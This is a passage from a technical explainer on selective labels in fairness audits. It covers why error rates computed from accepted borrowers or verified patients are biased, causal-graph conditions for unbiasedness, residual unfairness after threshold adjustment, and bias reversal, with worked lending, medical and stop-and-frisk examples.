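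Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the exercise on a 60,000-person survey from 2024. State samples ranged from 85 to 4,222 people, but for Trump's vote share their effective sizes all lay between 12 and 22. The 4,222 respondents in Texas were worth 19. In small states such as Vermont and Wyoming the conventional intervals contained the result, while in California and Texas the error exceeded ten standard errors. (Chooi calculated the effective sizes before the survey's own weighting and included respondents who didn't vote, which makes the raw data look somewhat worse.)

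Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination had the same problem. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues studied one that collected about 250,000 responses a week in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*. Its effective sample size in April 2021 was below 10, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). Meng summarizes the paradox as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." It goes away if the error bars include bias as well as sampling error, but drawing them that way requires knowing the bias.

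A lender usually can't estimate the correlation ρ, because everyone in the labelled sample has D = 1, so the sample alone contains no direct information about how D is correlated with anything. Meng notes that an analyst who could estimate ρ from the sample could subtract the error. Pollsters can use the results of the last election. Chooi used the average correlation from 2016 to correct the 2024 estimates of Trump's share, and the typical error across states fell from 13 points to 5. The correction worked because the bias had stayed much the same for eight years. Lenders have no equivalent of election results to show them the outcomes of refused applicants.

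### When no estimator will do

Although the naive rate is inconsistent, another estimator that uses the same labelled borrowers may be consistent. In the running example, acceptance depended only on the group and on whether the recorded feature was high or low, so a lender that knows its acceptance rates can divide its counts of accepted repayers by them. In group A, the 4,800 accepted repayers with a high feature give 4,800/0.8 = 6,000, and the 1,600 with a low feature give 1,600/0.4 = 4,000, so the estimated TPR is 6,000/(6,000 + 4,000) = 0.60. This estimate approaches the true TPR as the number of labelled borrowers grows.

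A quantity is unrecoverable if, given the available data and the stated assumptions, no estimator approaches it as the sample grows. Suppose loan officers also interviewed group A's applicants and wrote nothing down. The lender refused 7,200 low applicants. In one possible world, 2,400 of them would have repaid, as in the example. In another, the officers were good at spotting bad risks, and only 1,200 would have repaid. The lender's file is identical in both worlds, with the same features, the same decisions and the same outcomes for accepted borrowers. But the true TPR is 6,000/10,000 = 0.60 in the first world and 6,000/8,800 = 0.68 in the second. An estimator uses only the file, so it gives the same answer in both worlds and must be wrong in at least one, however many records there are.

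Economists call this an identification problem. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, distinguishes between what a researcher could conclude from an unlimited sample and the weaker conclusions that a finite sample allows. A larger sample makes the available conclusions more precise, but new kinds of conclusion require new knowledge about the population or a different way of sampling it. Manski also shows that, without such knowledge, the data can never rule out that accepted and refused people with the same features have the same outcomes. A lender therefore can't use its own file to test whether the interviews mattered. Even when the data can't determine the quantity exactly, they may still confine it to a range.

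Showing that no estimator can recover a quantity takes a separate proof from showing that one estimator is inconsistent. Goel and colleagues prove that when group membership directly affects repayment, the naive estimate of the chance of repayment given the other features, ignoring group, is inconsistent. They leave open whether a better estimator exists. For files that omit refused applicants entirely, they prove that no method can recover the distribution of features among all applicants from the accepted records, because acceptance depended on those features.

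Extra data helps if it can distinguish between possibilities that fit the existing data equally well. Goel and colleagues recommend keeping the features of refused applicants, which costs a lender little, and recording more of what human decision-makers take into account. Obtaining refused applicants' outcomes from another source, such as a credit bureau, would help more directly.

Labelling a surprisingly small number of applicants at random would also remove the bias. If the lender accepted 200 of group A's applicants by lottery, about 100 would repay, and the TPR estimated from them would be unbiased, with a standard error of about 5 points. Meng argues that small, high-quality samples deserve far more weight than their size alone would justify. An analyst who knew the bias in the selected sample would minimise the mean squared error by giving about 90% of the weight to those 100 repayers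 and 10% to the 6,400 selected ones.

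## The causal conditions under which the bias vanishes

The naive TPR equals the true TPR when the selection ratio is 1, meaning that the past lender accepted the repayers whom the classifier approves at the same rate as those it rejects. The naive FPR is right if the same holds among non-repayers. Together, these requirements mean that among people in one group with the same outcome, the classifier's decision gives no information about the past decision. In symbols,

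Ŷ ⟂ D | Y, G

which reads "Ŷ is independent of D given Y and G". An auditor who checks only equal opportunity needs this only for Y = 1.

A selection ratio can also equal 1 by accident. Suppose the classifier approves high earners, while the past lender considered both income and debts. Among high-earning repayers, the lender accepted 90% of those with small debts and 50% of those with large debts. Half of all high-earning repayers had small debts, so the lender accepted 70% of the group. Among low-earning repayers, it accepted 80% and 40% respectively, but three quarters had small debts, so it again accepted 70% overall. The naive TPR is therefore correct, even though the lender favoured high earners at each level of debt. If 60% of high-earning repayers had small debts, the lender would have accepted 74% of them, and the bias would return.

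An auditor can't count on such a coincidence, or confirm one without the outcomes of refused applicants. A more reliable argument starts from how the past decisions were made. Causal graphs help because they show which independences hold regardless of the exact percentages.

### Reading a causal graph

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. A path is any route between two variables that follows the arrows, forwards or backwards. Two variables can be statistically related only if some path between them is open. Whether a path is open depends on the variables in the middle of it and on which of them we condition on. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only people who have the same value of it.

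| Variable in the middle | Example | Without conditioning on it | After conditioning on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link in a chain | education → **income** → repayment | open | blocked |
| Common cause | repayment ← **income** → past acceptance | open | blocked |
| Common effect | income → **past acceptance** ← collateral | blocked | open |

The first two rows match most people's intuition. If education affects repayment only through income, education doesn't help predict repayment among people with the same income.

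The last row is less intuitive. Suppose a lender has 400 applicants, 100 for each combination of high or low income with or without collateral. Half of each income group has collateral, so income and collateral are unrelated. The lender accepts anyone who has a high income, collateral, or both. Among accepted applicants, 100 of the 200 high earners have collateral, compared with all 100 low earners, because the lender refused low earners without it. Restricting the data to accepted applicants has created a negative relationship between income and collateral.

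A common effect is also called a collider, because two arrows meet there. Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding (2010), in *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling*, explain that conditioning on something the collider causes also opens the path, because that variable carries information about the collider. Schubert and colleagues attribute their misleading ECG models to this effect, since the ECG and other symptoms both influence who gets the invasive test. Their model for detecting unstable angina, which can occur without any ECG changes, ranked patients worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.310.

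The general rule is called d-separation. A path is blocked if we condition on a chain link or common cause along it, or if it contains a collider and we condition on neither the collider nor anything it affects. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are d-separated, and the graph implies that they are independent.

### The lending graph

Goel and colleagues apply this rule to a simple model of lending. The applicant's features determine whether they repay (X → Y), and the past lender used the features, and possibly the group, to decide whom to accept (X → D, G → D). The classifier also uses the features (X → Ŷ). The graph also includes a copy of each variable that has a value only when D = 1. An auditor who calculates error rates from these copies gets the naive rates.

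The condition requires Ŷ and D to be independent given Y and G. One path between them is

Ŷ ← X → D

with X as a common cause. Conditioning on X would block this path, but an error rate conditions only on the outcome and the group. Y is not on the path. Knowing that someone repaid suggests that their features were good, but repayers still differ from one another. In group A, both the lender and the classifier prefer the repayers with a high value of the recorded feature. The path is therefore open.

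Goel and colleagues conclude from this, in their Proposition 1, that the naive error rates for a group are inconsistent under this graph. An open path shows only that the structure doesn't guarantee independence, so the proposition also needs an assumption that rules out coincidences like the one with debts. It also has trivial exceptions, such as a classifier that approves everyone. Neither a coincidence nor a trivial exception is likely to remove the bias for a classifier that uses the same kind of information as the past lender.

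Conditioning on X as well is not enough to recover a group's TPR. The classifier makes the same decision about everyone with the same features and group, so the TPR among them is either 0 or 1. The TPR of the whole group depends on how many repayers have each set of features, and selection distorts those numbers. Recovering them requires a further step, such as weighting.

### Ways of accepting people that leave the error rates right

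If the lender accepts people by lottery, no arrow points into D and the condition holds. Lenders seldom do this on a large scale because bad loans cost money, and a court could hardly release defendants at random. Medical researchers can sometimes choose at random which patients to examine fully, but this is inefficient when a disease is rare. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* (Bhasin, Bielinski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 2% of patients. A random sample of 500 would contain about 10 patients with the disease. If an algorithm identified 9 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its TPR would run from about 60% to nearly 100%.

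A lottery can also have different odds for each group. The only arrow into D then comes from G, and each rate is already calculated within a group. The lender could accept 80% of one group and 20% of another, and both groups' naive rates would be right. But the auditor has to compare the same groups the lottery used. If a lender runs a separate lottery in each region and the auditor compares men with women, region may still connect Ŷ and D. Real lenders are unlikely to accept applicants by group alone, since even a lender that discriminates by group usually assesses credit too.

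The condition also holds if selection depends only on the outcome and the group. This is called outcome-dependent sampling. The best-known example is the case-control study, in which researchers sample a set number of people with a disease and a set number without it. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, tried this design on data from 1,295 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. All had the definitive ultrasound, and 289 had a clot. A blood test called D-dimer was abnormal in 94% of the patients with a clot and 62% of those without.

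The researchers then repeatedly drew samples containing all 289 patients with a clot and 289 random patients without one. On average the blood test was abnormal in 94% of the patients with a clot and 61% of those without, so the TPR and FPR hardly changed, although the share of patients with a clot had risen from 22% to 50%. The share of abnormal results that correctly indicated a clot was 30% in the full study but would be about 60% if one simply counted the patients in the smaller sample. Biesheuvel and colleagues recovered the 30% by counting each patient without a clot 3.48 times, which they could do because they knew how many such patients the full study had.

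A case-control study gives unbiased error rates because the researchers select patients at random within each outcome. Some case-control studies also match patients on another characteristic, such as age. Didelez and colleagues' graph for such a study has arrows into selection from both the outcome and the matching variable. With matching on age, the error rates are unbiased within each age band, but the overall rates may still be biased.

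Samples from routine care usually fail the condition, because doctors use earlier test results to decide whom to examine. Biesheuvel and colleagues add that patients who turn out to be healthy may have been examined for an unrelated reason. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, describe growing concern about spectrum bias in case-control studies of diagnostic tests. This bias can arise when, for instance, a study compares severely ill patients with very healthy volunteers, two groups that are easy to tell apart. Severity then affects both selection and the test result among people with the same recorded outcome, so a path between selection and the test result stays open.

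A lender can't base acceptance directly on repayment, because repayment hasn't happened yet. The lender can use only predictors of repayment, and the classifier usually uses many of the same ones. Bail is similar, since a judge decides before anyone knows whether the defendant will return to court. *How to be fair?* (2024) nevertheless models selection bias by assuming that, given the group and the outcome, the features have a negligible effect on selection. This assumption is convenient for theory, but data simulated under it would show no bias in either error rate, so they can't represent past loan approvals.

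Outcome-dependent sampling can happen later, when someone selects records from loans that have already ended. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019) is a corrected version of the German credit data. It has 700 good loans and 300 bad ones from 1973 to 1975, and its compilers deliberately made bad loans far more common than they were among all loans. If they sampled randomly within the good and bad loans, this second selection leaves the TPR and FPR among borrowers unchanged, but it can't undo the bank's earlier selection of borrowers.

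There is one more possibility, that the lender used features unrelated to Ŷ among people in the same group with the same outcome. Suppose the classifier uses income and the past lender used savings, and these are unrelated among applicants. That sounds safe, but both affect repayment, so repayment is a collider:

Ŷ ← income → Y ← savings → D

An error rate conditions on Y, which opens this path. In an invented example, there are 1,000 applicants with each combination of income and savings:

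| | Would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|
| High income, savings | 900 | 100 |
| High income, no savings | 800 | 200 |
| Low income, savings | 800 | 200 |
| Low income, no savings | 200 | 800 |

The classifier approves everyone with a high income, so its true TPR is 1,700/2,700, or 0.63, and its true FPR is 300/1,300, or 0.23. If the past lender accepted only people with savings, and all of them, the naive TPR is 900/1,700, or 0.53, and the naive FPR is 100/300, or 0.33. The classifier looks worse on both measures, even though it and the lender used unrelated features. Low earners who repay are especially likely to have savings, so the lender accepted a larger share of the repayers whom the classifier misses than of those it approves.

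The condition is more plausible for influences on acceptance that are unrelated to either repayment or the classifier's features, such as whether a branch had money left to lend that week. Such influences are nearly random, and they play a part in a few real decisions.

### Which way the arrows point

In the savings example, the features cause the outcome. In other settings the outcome causes the features. Goel and colleagues mention skill, which determines a person's test scores. Suppose an employer hired people who passed a practical test, and an auditor now checks a classifier that uses a written test. Skilled people pass the written test 80% of the time, and among equally skilled people the two results are unrelated. The path is

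Ŷ ← written test ← skill → practical test → D

Here skill is the outcome Y, and it is a common cause of the features. Conditioning on it blocks the path between them, so 80% of the skilled people whom the employer hired also pass the written test, and the naive TPR is correct. In both examples the features are separate and the auditor conditions on the outcome, but conditioning opens the path when the features cause the outcome and blocks it when the outcome causes the features.

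The blocking is rarely complete. Skill comes in degrees, so people who count as skilled on a yes-or-no record still differ in skill. The best of them tend to do well on both tests, so hiring by one test still favours people who pass the other. Severity of disease has the same effect in medicine when a doctor chooses patients by their symptoms and a classifier reads their scans.

Machine learning researchers describe these cases as types of dataset shift, a change in the data between two populations. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) associates covariate shift with features that cause the outcome. The mix of features changes, but the chance of each outcome given the features stays the same. It associates label shift with outcomes that cause the features. The frequency of each outcome changes, but the distribution of features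 given the outcome stays the same, so the TPR and FPR do too. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming label shift when predicting diagnoses from symptoms, because diseases cause symptoms.

That advice applies to diseases becoming more or less common, not to doctors deciding whom to test from the same symptoms the classifier uses. In that case, the path Ŷ ← X → D is open whichever way the arrow between X and Y points, because Y is not on it. Reversing that arrow makes no difference in such a simple graph, since Y → X → D and Y ← X → D imply the same independences. Didelez and colleagues note that data on the variables can't distinguish such equivalent graphs.

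The direction starts to matter when the graph contains another variable. Goel and colleagues' example concerns estimating the chance of an outcome from the features. Suppose something unrecorded, such as coaching, influences both test scores and the past decision. The accepted people still give a consistent estimate if the scores determine the outcome, but not if skill determines the scores. In that case, the scores are a common effect of skill and coaching, and conditioning on them connects the two. The data alone may not be enough to tell which graph applies, so an analyst also needs to know something about the setting.

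### Selection on recorded features is a different condition

Many papers on selective labels assume that acceptance is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same features and group, or D ⟂ Y | X, G in the report's notation. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that selective labelling then counts as "missing at random" in missing-data statistics. The name can mislead, because the lender need not have chosen at random and could have accepted every applicant above some income and refused all the others.

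This assumption is easy to confuse with the one that makes the naive error rates right:

- Selection on recorded features compares people with the same features and says that acceptance is unrelated to their **outcome**.
- Correct naive error rates require comparing people with the same outcome and finding that acceptance is unrelated to the **classifier's decision**.

The running example satisfies the first condition and fails the second. The past lender used only the group and the recorded feature, yet group A's naive TPR is 0.75 instead of 0.60. Because the first condition holds, the repayment rate for each kind of applicant is the same among those accepted as among all applicants. In group A, it is 75% for high applicants and 33% for low ones. But selection changes the mix, since high applicants make up 40% of all applicants and 57% of those the lender accepted.

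Goel and colleagues' Proposition 2 covers a fully automated lender that based its decisions only on recorded features and the applicant's group. The accepted records are enough to estimate the chance of repayment given those features, but not how common the features are among all applicants, and the true error rates depend on both. The lender can recover these rates if it also has the features of the applicants it refused and if every kind of applicant had some chance of acceptance, a condition called overlap.

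Diagnostic tests are a more extreme case. Begg and Greenes's correction assumes that only the test result affected who had the definitive examination. If the result is on file, this is selection on a recorded feature, but it also connects D directly to Ŷ. In the cancer screening example, that connection produced selection ratios of 7.5.

Kallus and Zhou show the same thing in a simulation of 100,000 loan applicants from two groups. Approval depends only on the group, the number of bank accounts and the number of missed payments. By construction, the chance of repayment given these features is the same among approved applicants as among all applicants. The combinations of TPR and FPR that a lender can achieve by moving its cutoff still differ considerably between approved applicants and all applicants. Even a perfect model of each person's risk doesn't remove the bias if the auditor averages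 the model's errors over approved applicants only.

An ideal model trained on selected people gives correct risks for everyone if its features d-separate selection from the outcome, but its average performance will still generally differ between the selected people and the full population (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*).

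### Which measures survive which kind of selection

The bias vanishes under a different independence condition for each kind of measure. The TPR is the share of people who would repay that the classifier approves, and the FPR is the share of those who would not repay that it approves. The positive predictive value is the share of approved people who would repay, and the negative predictive value is the share of rejected people who would not. Calibration similarly compares a numerical score with the outcomes of the people who receive it, such as whether 75% of those with a score of 0.75 repay.

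The table gives the values for group A under two past policies, the lender's from the running example and a hypothetical one that selects 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers, whatever their features.

| Measure | Its naive value is right if | True value | Selection by feature | Selection by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | Ŷ ⟂ D given Y and G | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| FPR | Ŷ ⟂ D given Y and G | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
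| Positive predictive value | Y ⟂ D given Ŷ and G | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Negative predictive value | Y ⟂ D given Ŷ and G | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Calibration (share repaying at a score of 0.75) | Y ⟂ D given the score and G | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Overall accuracy | whether Ŷ is correct ⟂ D given G | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Approval rate | Ŷ ⟂ D given G | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

In the two-by-two table of classifier decisions and outcomes, the running example's lender accepted 80% of the people in both cells of the "classifier approves" row and 40% in both cells of the "classifier rejects" row. Predictive values compare people within a row, so they stay right. The TPR and FPR compare people within a column, where the acceptance rates differ, so they are biased. If selection depends only on the outcome, the acceptance rates are equal within each column but differ within each row, so the TPR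 and FPR are right and the predictive values are biased. If all four measures are right and no cell is empty, the lender must have accepted all four cells at the same rate.

Bhasin and colleagues give a medical example of selection by the classifier's decision. An algorithm searched the records of 1,100 patients for a disease and flagged 100 of them. The researchers imagined checking 50 flagged and 50 unflagged patients by hand. Of those checked, 49 of the flagged patients had the disease and 47 of the unflagged patients did not. The predictive values of 0.98 and 0.94 are valid for all 1,100 patients. But the naive TPR is 49/52, or 0.94, while the true figure is about 0.62, because the 3 missed cases among the 50 unflagged patients checked correspond to about 60 among all 1,000 unflagged patients.

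Switching to predictive values would not reliably remove the bias. They are correct in the running example because the classifier's decision captures everything the lender used. Suppose that group A's 8,000 high applicants include 4,000 with very high incomes, 90% of whom would repay, and 4,000 with fairly high incomes, 60% of whom would. The lender accepted all of the first kind and 60% of the second, which is still 80% of high applicants. The positive predictive value among accepted people is then 5,040/6,400, or 0.79, although the true value is still 0.75. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) makes the same point about calibration. If people with different features and risks share a score, a change in the mix of features can change the outcome rate at that score.

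Medical data can violate both conditions at once. *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of thyroid diagnosis, found that verification bias was the most frequent bias in the studies it covered, because generally only surgically removed nodules had a confirmed diagnosis. Such samples probably contain too few benign nodules, which tends to raise the positive predictive value and lower the negative one, and can make a test designed to rule out cancer look less useful than it is. Fawkes and colleagues studied how far several kinds of data bias could shift each fairness measure. They found that criteria based on predictive values were the most fragile and demographic parity was the most robust.

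The naive approval rate in the table is wrong under both policies, but a lender that has kept the features of refused applicants doesn't need it. Valdrighi and colleagues leave demographic parity out of their study for this reason.

*How to be fair?* shows that selection by outcome distorts calibration by multiplying the odds of a favourable outcome, for any given features and group, by the acceptance rate of people with Y = 1 divided by that of people with Y = 0. In group A this factor is 80/20 = 4, so a high applicant's true odds of repaying are 3, but the odds in the selected data are 12, a probability of 0.92.

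If the factor is the same in every group, all the scores are wrong, but a given score still corresponds to the same risk in each group. Pfohl and colleagues tested this with simulated data. They also simulated selection that kept 80% of people with Y = 0 in both groups, but 50% of those with Y = 1 in one group and 25% in the other. An ideal model trained on those data would give someone whose true probability is 50% a score of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second. The measured calibration curves matched the theory.

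Neither kind of selection changes the odds ratio, which is the odds of approval among repayers divided by the odds of approval among non-repayers. In group A it is 6, both for all applicants and under each past policy. Didelez and colleagues concentrate on odds ratios because these do not depend on how common each outcome is. But the odds ratio only measures how strongly the classifier's decisions are associated with repayment, so a strict classifier and a lenient one can have the same ratio and very different error rates.

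### Checking the condition with refused applicants

A lender that has kept the features of refused applicants can sometimes show that its naive error rates are wrong, though it can't confirm that they are right without those applicants' outcomes. Suppose the condition holds in group A. The classifier would then approve 75% of the refused applicants who would have repaid and 33% of those who would not, just as it does among accepted borrowers. Its approval rate among all refused applicants would therefore be between 33% and 75%, whatever the share who would have repaid. A rate outside that range would show that at least one of the naive error rates is wrong.

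The lender refused 8,800 people in group A, and the classifier approves 1,600 of them, or 18%. That is outside the range between the naive FPR and the naive TPR, so the two rates can't both be right. In group B the classifier approves 3,200 of the 14,000 refused applicants, or 23%, which is well below the range of 60% to 90%. The check requires no knowledge of the past policy, although with small samples the lender would have to allow for chance. Passing it proves little, because with a naive TPR of 0.90 and a naive FPR of 0.10, almost any approval rate among the refused would fall inside the range.

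## What happens when a classifier is made fair using the biased rates

The naive rates can mislead someone checking a classifier. If a lender also uses them to adjust the classifier, the bias affects who gets a loan.

Hardt and colleagues proposed a simple adjustment that doesn't require retraining the model. The lender uses a score that ranks applicants by their chance of repaying, and approves those above a threshold. To achieve equal opportunity, it gives each group its own threshold, chosen so that the TPR is the same in every group. The groups could share many different TPRs, and the lender picks the one that minimises the cost of its mistakes. Equalized odds is harder because one threshold per group has to match two rates, so the lender may need to decide some cases at random.

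To set the thresholds, a lender needs to know how scores are distributed among each group's repayers. With selective labels, it knows this only for the repayers it accepted, so it chooses thresholds that match the naive TPRs across groups and then applies those thresholds to all applicants.

### A second lender with matching naive rates

Suppose a second lender has done this, and each of its two groups contains 10,000 applicants who would repay.

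| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers the classifier approves | 7,500 | 6,000 |
| Of these, accepted in the past | 6,750 (90%) | 3,600 (60%) |
| Repayers the classifier rejects | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Of these, accepted in the past | 750 (30%) | 400 (10%) |
| **Naive TPR** | 6,750/7,500 = 0.90 | 3,600/4,000 = 0.90 |
| **True TPR** | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Multiplying the true odds of 3 and 1.5 by the selection ratios of 3 and 6 gives naive odds of 9 in both groups. An auditor using the lender's loan records would certify that the classifier satisfies equal opportunity, although the true TPRs are 15 points apart.

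A classifier with equal true TPRs would fail the same audit. Suppose the lender lowered group B's threshold until the classifier approved 7,500 of that group's repayers, as in group A. If the past lender had accepted a tenth of the 1,500 newly approved repayers, group B's naive TPR would rise to 3,750/4,000, or 0.94. The classifier would then seem to favour group B by 4 points.

The adjustment can also make a fair classifier unfair. In the running example, both groups had a true TPR of 0.60, but the naive TPRs were 0.75 for group A and 0.90 for group B. The lender could lower group B's naive TPR to 0.75 by rejecting one in six of its high applicants at random, but this would lower its true TPR to 0.50, 10 points below group A's. Or the lender could raise group A's naive TPR to 0.90 by approving 60% of its low applicants at random, but this would raise its true TPR to 0.84, 24 points above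 group B's.

The lender won't be able to detect the mistake from later loans, because the new classifier will determine who gets them. Valdrighi and colleagues proved that a policy evaluated on data from its own decisions always shows a TPR gap of zero.

### When the same group loses again

Kallus and Zhou call the gap that remains after such an adjustment residual unfairness. Their analysis compares the scores of accepted repayers with the scores of all repayers. For a threshold θ in group g, define

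shift_g(θ) = true TPR − naive TPR

This shift also equals the share of accepted repayers who score at or below θ minus the share of all repayers who do. If the past lender preferred high scorers, accepted repayers have higher scores than repayers in general, so the shift is negative.

Each group's true TPR is its naive TPR plus its shift. The adjustment makes the naive TPRs equal, so they cancel when we subtract one group from the other. This gives their Proposition 1:

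true TPR of A − true TPR of B = shift_A(θ_A) − shift_B(θ_B)

For the second lender, the shifts are −0.15 and −0.30, and their difference is the 15-point gap.

Kallus and Zhou then ask when the gap will disadvantage the group that the past lender screened more harshly. They describe such screening as "disparate benefit of the doubt". Among applicants who would repay, a lender that gives group A the benefit of the doubt accepts many from group A with mediocre scores, but requires excellent scores from those in group B.

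In the strong version of this condition, group A's accepted repayers have lower scores overall than all its repayers, and group B's have higher ones, where "overall" means that the comparison holds or is a tie at every threshold. Shift_A is then never negative and shift_B never positive, so group B is never ahead, whatever common TPR is chosen. If neither comparison is ever a tie, group B is behind under every adjusted classifier except those that approve everyone or no one.

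Few lenders would meet the strong condition, because a lender that wants to be repaid prefers high scores in both groups. Under the weak condition, both shifts may be negative, but every value of shift_A must exceed every value of shift_B over a range of thresholds that includes both groups' thresholds. In Kallus and Zhou's simulated loan data, this is enough to show that matching the naive TPRs at any value between 0.58 and 0.95 leaves the underprivileged group with a lower true TPR.

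"Harsher" here refers to the scores a group's repayers needed, so a low acceptance rate alone does not make a lender harsher. If a lender chose applicants by a separate lottery in each group, both shifts would be zero however few people it accepted, and the adjustment would work.

Which group the adjustment disadvantages can also depend on small details of the selection rule. Kallus and Zhou treated a set of credit card holders as the full population and hid the 10% with the lowest incomes. Over a range of thresholds, adjusting the classifier for fairness on the remaining data disadvantaged people below the median age of about 32. When they instead hid the 10% with the lowest income per dependent, the adjustment disadvantaged the older half. Younger people in the data tended to earn less but also had smaller households.

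### Stop and frisk in New York

Kallus and Zhou tested the idea on records from Stop, Question and Frisk, a programme under which New York police stopped people in the street and sometimes searched them. Police made around 600,000 stops in 2011 and found no evidence of a crime in about 90% of them. The records cover only people the police chose to stop.

Kallus and Zhou used records of stops for suspected weapon possession to train a model to predict whether a person was innocent, meaning that a search would find no weapon. They imagined police using the model to decide whom to stop and search. Innocence is the favourable outcome, Y = 1, so one minus the TPR is the share of innocent people the model wrongly targets. They set a threshold for each group so that this share was equal across groups in the stop records, then estimated each group's share for the whole city. They did the same for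 equalized odds, which also equalises the share of armed people the model misses.

| | Equal opportunity: innocent people targeted | Equalized odds: innocent people targeted | Equalized odds: armed people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All groups, stop records** | 11% | 14% | 20% |
| White, city | 11% | 15% | 22% |
| Black, city | 14% | 17% | 15% |
| Black Hispanic, city | 15% | 19% | 15% |
| Other, city | 16% | 17% | 18% |
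| White Hispanic, city | 20% | 22% | 12% |

Under the equal opportunity rule, innocent white Hispanic people are almost twice as likely to be targeted as innocent white people. Equalized odds narrows the spread from 9 points to 7, which Kallus and Zhou attribute to its making more decisions at random. But it misses armed white people more often than armed people in any other group.

The city figures are estimates, since nobody searched a representative sample of New Yorkers. Kallus and Zhou weighted the stop records to match the census distribution of race and police precinct, capping the weights at 10. They also assumed that, within each precinct and racial group, the remaining features have the same distribution among residents as among people the police stopped. This is hard to believe, because those features include 30 possible reasons for suspicion, and police stop people for those reasons.

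The figures probably describe only what would happen if police made the same kinds of stops but spread them across precincts and races in proportion to population. They show that parity can fail when that mix changes, but they are much weaker evidence of how often the model would target an ordinary innocent resident.

### Bias reversal

In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, which they call bias reversal. In their model, the more harshly the past decision-maker treated a group, the more an algorithm trained on the resulting data favours that group.

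Their decision-maker sees the recorded features X, the group G and some unrecorded information U, and accepts anyone whose expected outcome is above a bar. It sets a higher bar for the disadvantaged group, as though accepting its members had an added downside. Economists call this taste-based discrimination. The algorithm is then trained on the accepted people to predict the outcome from X and G, but not U.

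Suppose 100 applicants in group B have identical recorded features. Fifty of them impressed the loan officer in an interview, and 45 of those would repay. Of the other 50, 25 would repay. The true repayment rate for people with these features is therefore 70%.

| | Past lender's bar | Whom it accepted | Rate the algorithm learns | Algorithm's decision, with a cutoff of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
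| Milder lender | 45% | all 100 | 70% | rejects all 100 |
| Harsher lender | 60% | the 50 who impressed | 90% | approves all 100 |

The harsher lender approved only people who interviewed well. The algorithm has no interview data, so it attributes their success to their recorded features and group. Its prediction is 20 points too high, but the error favours group B. Rambachan and Roth also separate accuracy from favourability. As the decision-maker becomes harsher, the predictions become less accurate and more favourable.

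Police searches are the opposite case, because harsher treatment produces more data. Officers who need little reason to search Black pedestrians will search many who carry nothing, so an algorithm trained on those searches estimates a lower risk for Black pedestrians. Rambachan and Roth simulated this with New York stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, removing some searches to imitate officers with different degrees of bias while keeping the total number the same for each degree. As the simulated bias against Black people grew, fewer of them fell in the top half of predicted risk.

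The result depends on what the algorithm predicts. If it learns to imitate past decisions, greater harshness towards a group in those decisions makes the algorithm less favourable to that group. The same happens if the dataset records every unseen outcome as zero. The simulation confirmed both effects. Leaving group membership out of the features can also change the result, unless the other features reveal group membership.

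Reversing past prejudice is not necessarily good for the lender, since the reversal works through inflated predictions. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms*, a 2022 follow-up, models firms that choose between an algorithm that reverses past prejudice and one that passes it on. It finds that the reversing algorithm does better on average where past discrimination was mild, and the one that passes it on does better where discrimination was severe.

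### What separates the two results

Both papers start with a prejudiced decision-maker and selective labels, but they make different assumptions and measure different things.

| | Kallus and Zhou | Rambachan and Roth |
|---|---|---|
| What the past decision used | recorded features and group, in their main interpretation | recorded features, group and unrecorded information |
| What selection distorts | the mix of scores among repayers | the predicted outcome for people with given features |
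| How the algorithm decides | group thresholds that equalise naive rates | one cutoff, with no fairness adjustment |
| What "worse for the group" means | a lower true TPR than the other group | fewer approvals than after a milder past |

The assumption about what information the past lender had matters most. If the lender used only recorded features, the algorithm learns the correct repayment rates however high the bar was. In the example, 70% of the applicants repay, and without the interviews the lender cannot select the better ones. Bias reversal then disappears, but residual unfairness can remain because the mix of scores among accepted repayers still changes.

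The two studies of stop and frisk differ in how they treat the officers' recorded reasons for suspicion. Kallus and Zhou give them to the model as part of X, while Rambachan and Roth hide them from the algorithm so that they stand in for U.

Unrecorded information doesn't rule out residual unfairness, however, because Proposition 1 is arithmetic and holds whatever the past lender knew. A fairness adjustment can also cancel the benefit of reversal. When a group's threshold is set to reach a given TPR, who gets accepted depends only on the order of scores within that group. If harsh screening inflates all of group B's scores by the same amount, the threshold rises by that amount too and the inflation helps nobody. The accepted repayers can still be unrepresentative, which leaves the threshold too high.

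The results also concern different questions. Rambachan and Roth compare how a group is treated after harsh past decisions with how it is treated after milder ones, and take no position on whether either treatment is fair. A group could gain from bias reversal and still have a lower true TPR than the other group. So a lender that knows only that its past decisions were prejudiced can't tell which way its new classifier will err. It also needs to know what its loan officers saw and how it trained and adjusted the model.

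### A case where the adjustment works

Imposing equal opportunity on biased data sometimes repairs the classifier. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies training data from which some of group B's repayers are missing at random, regardless of their features.

Suppose the best possible classifier would approve 1,000 people in group B, of whom 700 would repay. If 60% of the repayers are missing from the data, only 280 remain, alongside 300 non-payers. A classifier trained only to minimise errors would reject all 580, because non-payers now outnumber repayers. Equal opportunity prevents this, because rejecting group B's repayers would require rejecting group A's as well, which would cause many errors in the larger group.

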